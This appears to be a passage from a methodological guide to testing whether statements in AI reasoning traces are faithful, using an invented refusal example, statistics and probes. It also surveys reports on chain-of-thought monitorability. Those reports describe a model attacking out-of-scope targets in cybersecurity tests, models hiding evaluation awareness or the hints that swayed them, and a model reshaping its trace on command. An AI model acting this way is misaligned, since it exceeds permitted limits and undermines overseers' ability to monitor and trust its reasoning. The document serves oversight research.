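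When a prefix is locked, with a refusal rate of 0.98 for example, the common alternatives to sentence 3 must also lead to refusal nearly every time, so replacing that sentence will have almost no measurable effect. But the model might refuse so reliably because it always brings up misuse sooner or later. To test this, the experimenter should skip the replacement and remove the idea of misuse from the whole trace.

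### Replacing the statement

When the prefix is open, the experimenter compares two sets of 100 runs. The first set keeps sentence 3. In the second, the model writes a replacement for it, and the experimenter resamples any replacement that also brings up misuse. A model is less likely to ignore these on-policy replacements than handwritten ones.

Suppose the model refuses in 85 runs with sentence 3 and in 45 with the alternatives. The difference is 0.40, with a standard error of

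√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.061

and a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.52. Sentence 3 clearly matters.

The numbers should also be consistent with each other. If the model raises misuse at this point in 40% of its free continuations, the rate before the statement should be about 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.61, which matches the measured rate. A large mismatch could mean that sentence 3 is unusual among the doubts the model writes there, or that something went wrong in the experiment.

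Each run needs a freshly drawn alternative. If the experimenter draws only ten alternatives and continues each one ten times, runs that share an alternative tend to end the same way. If the correlation between such runs is 0.3, the true standard error for that set is almost twice what the formula gives.

The number of runs determines how small a shift the comparison can find. For refusal rates near 0.5, the smallest shift that a test at the 5% level will detect four times out of five is roughly

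δ = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of answers in each set. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

| Answers in each set | Smallest shift detected four times out of five |
|---|---|
| 25 | 40 percentage points |
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 400 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,600 | 5 percentage points |

As in the stance test, with 100 answers in each set, an observed difference of 14 points is enough to be statistically significant. But a true shift of 14 points would produce an observed difference that large only about half the time, so a shift must be 20 points to be detected reliably.

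The experimenter should also choose the statement before looking at any results. Someone who tests every sentence of a 20-sentence trace at the 5% level can expect one false positive if none of them matters.

### Removing the idea

In many of the runs where an alternative replaces the statement, the model raises misuse later in different words. The experimenter then resamples from each of those points until the idea no longer appears. The statement's resilience is the number of attempts this takes.

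If the model refuses in only 20 of 100 runs that never mention misuse, the gap from the 85 refusals with sentence 3 grows from 40 points to 65. The larger figure is best treated as an upper limit on the sentence's effect, because in many of the runs that never mention misuse, the model would have complied anyway.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same idea. Macar and colleagues used a program for this, with the median similarity as the cut-off. This is workable for thousands of sentences, but a person should check the program's output when testing a single statement. For example, a program could miss that "Some people do this to their wives" is about misuse, because the sentence doesn't use the word.

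### Following the internal state

If the model's activations are available, the experimenter can apply a probe after each sentence. Suppose the probe, trained on other requests to predict the refusal rate, gives 0.35 after sentence 1, 0.58 after sentence 2 and 0.83 after sentence 3. The model was already undecided when it wrote "Wait", so sentence 3 could be a true report of doubt, although its wording suggests the doubt had only just arisen.

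This evidence is weaker than it looks because this probe, like the first-token probe, can't distinguish between runs with the same preceding text. It therefore can't explain why the model wrote "Wait" in a particular run. Testing whether the words follow the internal state requires comparing different prefixes.

Suppose the request is changed so that the mother has agreed to the tracking. If the probe then gives 0.04 after a similar second sentence, and the model raises misuse in 3 of 100 runs instead of 40, this would support reading sentence 3 as a report of doubt. The usual limits of probes still apply. In particular, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to write "wait" rather than doubt.

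An experimenter can also try to make the model disregard a sentence without changing the text. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations at steps that strongly affected the answer and subtracted the average at steps that hardly affected it. They then tested whether removing this difference from the activations at a corrupted step would stop the model from following the step's errors. If doing the same at sentence 3 lowered the refusal rate about as much as replacing the sentence did, two different methods would agree on the sentence's effect. However, the difference was computed from mathematical reasoning and may not work for refusals.

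### Does the decision follow the cited reason?

Sentence 4 says that nothing shows the phone is the mother's. The experimenter now changes the request itself, as Rastogi did with the profiles of rejected candidates. One version adds a line establishing that the phone is hers, and another deletes "without her noticing". The model answers each version 100 times, writing a new trace each time, because the old trace would contradict some of the new requests.

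| Refusals out of 100 | Ownership not shown | Ownership established |
|---|---|---|
| With "without her noticing" | 70 | 66 |
| Without those words | 12 | 10 |

Establishing ownership lowers the refusal rate by 4 points, with a 95% interval from a 17-point fall to a 9-point rise. Adding an equally long line about the weather gives 71 refusals, so the extra text makes little difference. Deleting "without her noticing" lowers the rate by 58 points. The secrecy therefore accounts for most of the refusals, and the reason in sentence 4 accounts for few, if any.

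The experimenter needs the version with both changes because one reason can mask the effect of the other. If secrecy and doubtful ownership were each enough for a refusal, the refusal rate would stay near 70 when only one was changed and fall only when both were. In this case, removing the secrecy alone lowers the rate.

A failed test doesn't quite prove that the cited reason has no effect on the refusal. A stalker could also write that the phone belongs to their mother, so the model may not treat the added line as true. The experimenter could supply the fact from a more credible source, such as a message from the phone company, and then read the new traces. If the model treats the phone as the mother's in those traces but refuses just as often, giving some other reason, the reasons look interchangeable.

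These runs also show what usually determines the decision, which may differ from what determined it in this trace. Sentences 1 to 3 fit the request whether or not it establishes ownership, so the experimenter can keep them, add the fact of ownership to the request, and continue the trace from there.

### Causes the trace leaves out

Researchers can test a reason cited in the trace by checking whether it affects the decision. In studies with hints, they start from a known influence and check whether the trace mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer. About 88% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 33% of the final answers did.

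That study searched for keywords, but a model can mention something without admitting that it influenced the answer. For example, it can write that a professor favours B, claim to work the problem out independently, and then choose B. In the invented trace, sentence 1 repeats "without her noticing". A keyword search would count this as disclosing the real cause of the refusal, although the trace never gives secrecy as its reason.

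The result can depend considerably on how strictly a grader defines a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that a judge model rated 69.7% of traces as faithful, while a method based partly on matching text patterns gave 82.6% for the same data. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appeal to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Social-pressure hints led to less faithful traces than hints that involve breaking a rule.

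It would be unfair to expect every trace to mention an influence, because some of the answers would have been the same without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Applied to refusals, the share due to a feature of the request is

*R* = (*q*_with − *q*_without) / *q*_with

where the two rates are those with and without the feature. For the secrecy, *R* = (0.70 − 0.12) / 0.70 = 0.83. If *m* is the share of refusing traces that give the feature as a reason, the corrected score is

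score = min(*m* / *R*, 1)

If 21 of the 70 refusing traces give secrecy as a reason, *m* is 0.30 and the score is 0.36. This means the traces give that reason a little over a third as often as they should.

The score becomes unreliable when the influence is small. If a feature changes the refusal rate by 5 points and the standard error is 7, *R* could have almost any value from zero upwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore omits results from such tests when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

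Even a reason that passes the test can conceal another influence. In their experiment on job applicants, Macar and colleagues kept each résumé the same but gave the applicant names typical of Black or white men and women. The traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. But remarks that made an interview more or less likely appeared at different rates for Black women and white men, and these differences ran in the same direction as the bias in the decisions (a correlation of 0.25). On average, the presence or absence of such remarks accounted for 77.5% of the effect of the names. However, this figure comes from a regression, and the result was significant for only five of eight résumés.

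A remark that the applicant is overqualified can therefore be a real reason for rejection, even when the applicant's name influences how often the model thinks of that reason. For the phone request, the experimenter should also vary details that the trace doesn't mention, such as the user's apparent gender or tone.

### From results to a verdict

Before starting, the experimenter needs to decide the smallest effect that would matter, which is 10 percentage points in this table. The last column gives invented results for sentence 3.

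| Pattern of results | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals change when the model writes something else, or when the idea is absent throughout | Working step | Refusal rate 0.85 with the sentence and 0.45 without it |
| Any effect is below the limit, but there is internal evidence of doubt, and the model voices doubt mainly where that evidence appears | True report without effect | 0.52 and 0.50, from 1,600 answers each; the probe stays near 0.5 |
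| The sentence has no effect in the original trace, but leads to refusal once the experimenter corrupts the earlier text | Real but redundant check | 0.98 and 0.98; after corruption, 0.80 with the sentence and 0.30 without it |
| The sentence has no effect in either condition, and the internal state shows a settled decision | Performed | 0.98 and 0.98; after corruption, 0.30 and 0.30; the probe is at 0.97 before the trace begins |
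| The interval is too wide, the tests disagree, or a necessary test is impossible | Undecided | 0.58 and 0.50, from 100 answers each |

A redundant check isn't a working step in the trace where it appears, because it doesn't change the odds of harm there. It should still be given a separate verdict, because the same sentence could prevent harm if the earlier reasoning went wrong. A statement can also be both a working step and a true report.

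In the worked example, sentence 3 is a working step and probably a true report of doubt. The reason given in sentence 4 is mostly not why the model refuses. A developer could rely on the reflection as a safeguard, but would be wrong to expect the refusals to stop once users prove that the phone is their mother's.

### Why so many statements remain undecided

One clear difference in refusal rates is enough to show that a reflective statement affects the outcome. To call a statement performed, an experimenter must rule out both an effect on the outcome and a matching internal state. With 100 answers in each set and refusal rates near 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points either way, so a 10-point effect is still possible even if the observed difference is zero.

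Estimates are much more precise at locked prefixes, where about three quarters of the changes of stance that Ri and colleagues examined occurred. But a sentence that has no effect at such a prefix could be a true report, a redundant check or a performance. To tell these apart, researchers need access to the activations or a way to weaken the other reasons for refusing.

Corrupting the earlier sentences in a reasoning trace doesn't always lower the refusal rate. If the rate stays at 0.98 when sentences 1 and 2 are corrupted, the request alone is probably enough to make the model refuse. The experimenter then can't tell from the outcome whether sentence 3 could have led to a refusal by itself. Changing the request might solve this problem, but it might also give the model a different question to reflect on.

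Another reason is the number of runs required. The worked example uses 900 complete runs to test a single statement, not counting the discarded ones or the probe. Detecting shifts of 5 points instead of 20 would take 16 times as many. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to analysis afterwards than to monitoring a model while it works.

### When the trace or the activations are closed

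Many companies show users only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a "wait" or make a hesitant passage sound decisive. Users also usually can't restart the model from a chosen sentence. These limits rule out replacing the statement, removing the idea and following a probe.

An outsider can still change the request, because this test requires only the final answers. They can fill in all four cells of the ownership and secrecy table to learn what drives the refusals, then compare this with the reason in the summary. But a mismatch could come from the summary rather than the trace.

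The final answer is a poor substitute for the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that when the trace mentioned the hint, the answer omitted it 63% of the time. In only 48 of the 10,506 cases did the answer mention the hint when the trace did not.

Testers who can read and restart the raw trace but can't see the activations can run every test except the internal ones. If the model refuses in about half of the runs restarted just before a doubt, that is indirect evidence that the doubt was real, since the model's state at that point leads to both outcomes.

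In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces and relevant details of the model's design. They acknowledge that competitors could use the traces to train their own models, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information missing from the final answer. Some outside evaluators have already had limited access. The evaluation group METR received raw traces from developers during a pilot risk assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see its traces on two of those days. It could not see the traces of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

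### What developers report

OpenAI tests its models with what *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, calls an intervention evaluation. The tester makes a controlled change, such as adding a hint, and a second model judges whether the change influenced the answer. This resembles the test of the cited reason, but it gives results for groups of cases rather than for a single statement.

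GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when the model evaluating them could read only their traces. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty, and much of the gap closed when traces of equal length were compared. The gap remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that appeared independent of it. In the health test, Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the answer can sometimes be more informative than the trace.

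The system card also describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In runs chosen as likely to tempt the model beyond its permitted scope, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning trace every time, yet often went on to attack targets outside it. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, it did so in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500.

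Changing the wording had a large effect, which suggests that the model responds to clear rules about scope. The effect doesn't show what the model's remarks about scope contributed, because nobody replaced or removed them. Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute couldn't yet determine how much this influenced Astra's actions.

Astra can also change how it writes its trace when instructed. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking hardly ever did (1.7%). When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so this ability matters most for tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.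 Astra can do considerably more of these tasks than earlier models could.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, says that traces tend to be unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need them, and should be informative on difficult ones. If that is right, traces will be trustworthy on fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

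Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 reasons at significant rates about being graded, and doesn't always put this reasoning into words. Studies of the model's internals also indicated that it recognised some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Testing the sentences in a trace can't reveal considerations that the model leaves out of it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about an earlier model, and adds that many of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

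According to Davies and Bearman, Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its traces remain legible and informative. They found that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of faithfulness but measure it differently, and that Google doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety reports. None of the three companies publishes a full set of tests covering reasons made up after the decision, text that supports hidden computation without describing it, and meaning concealed in word choice.
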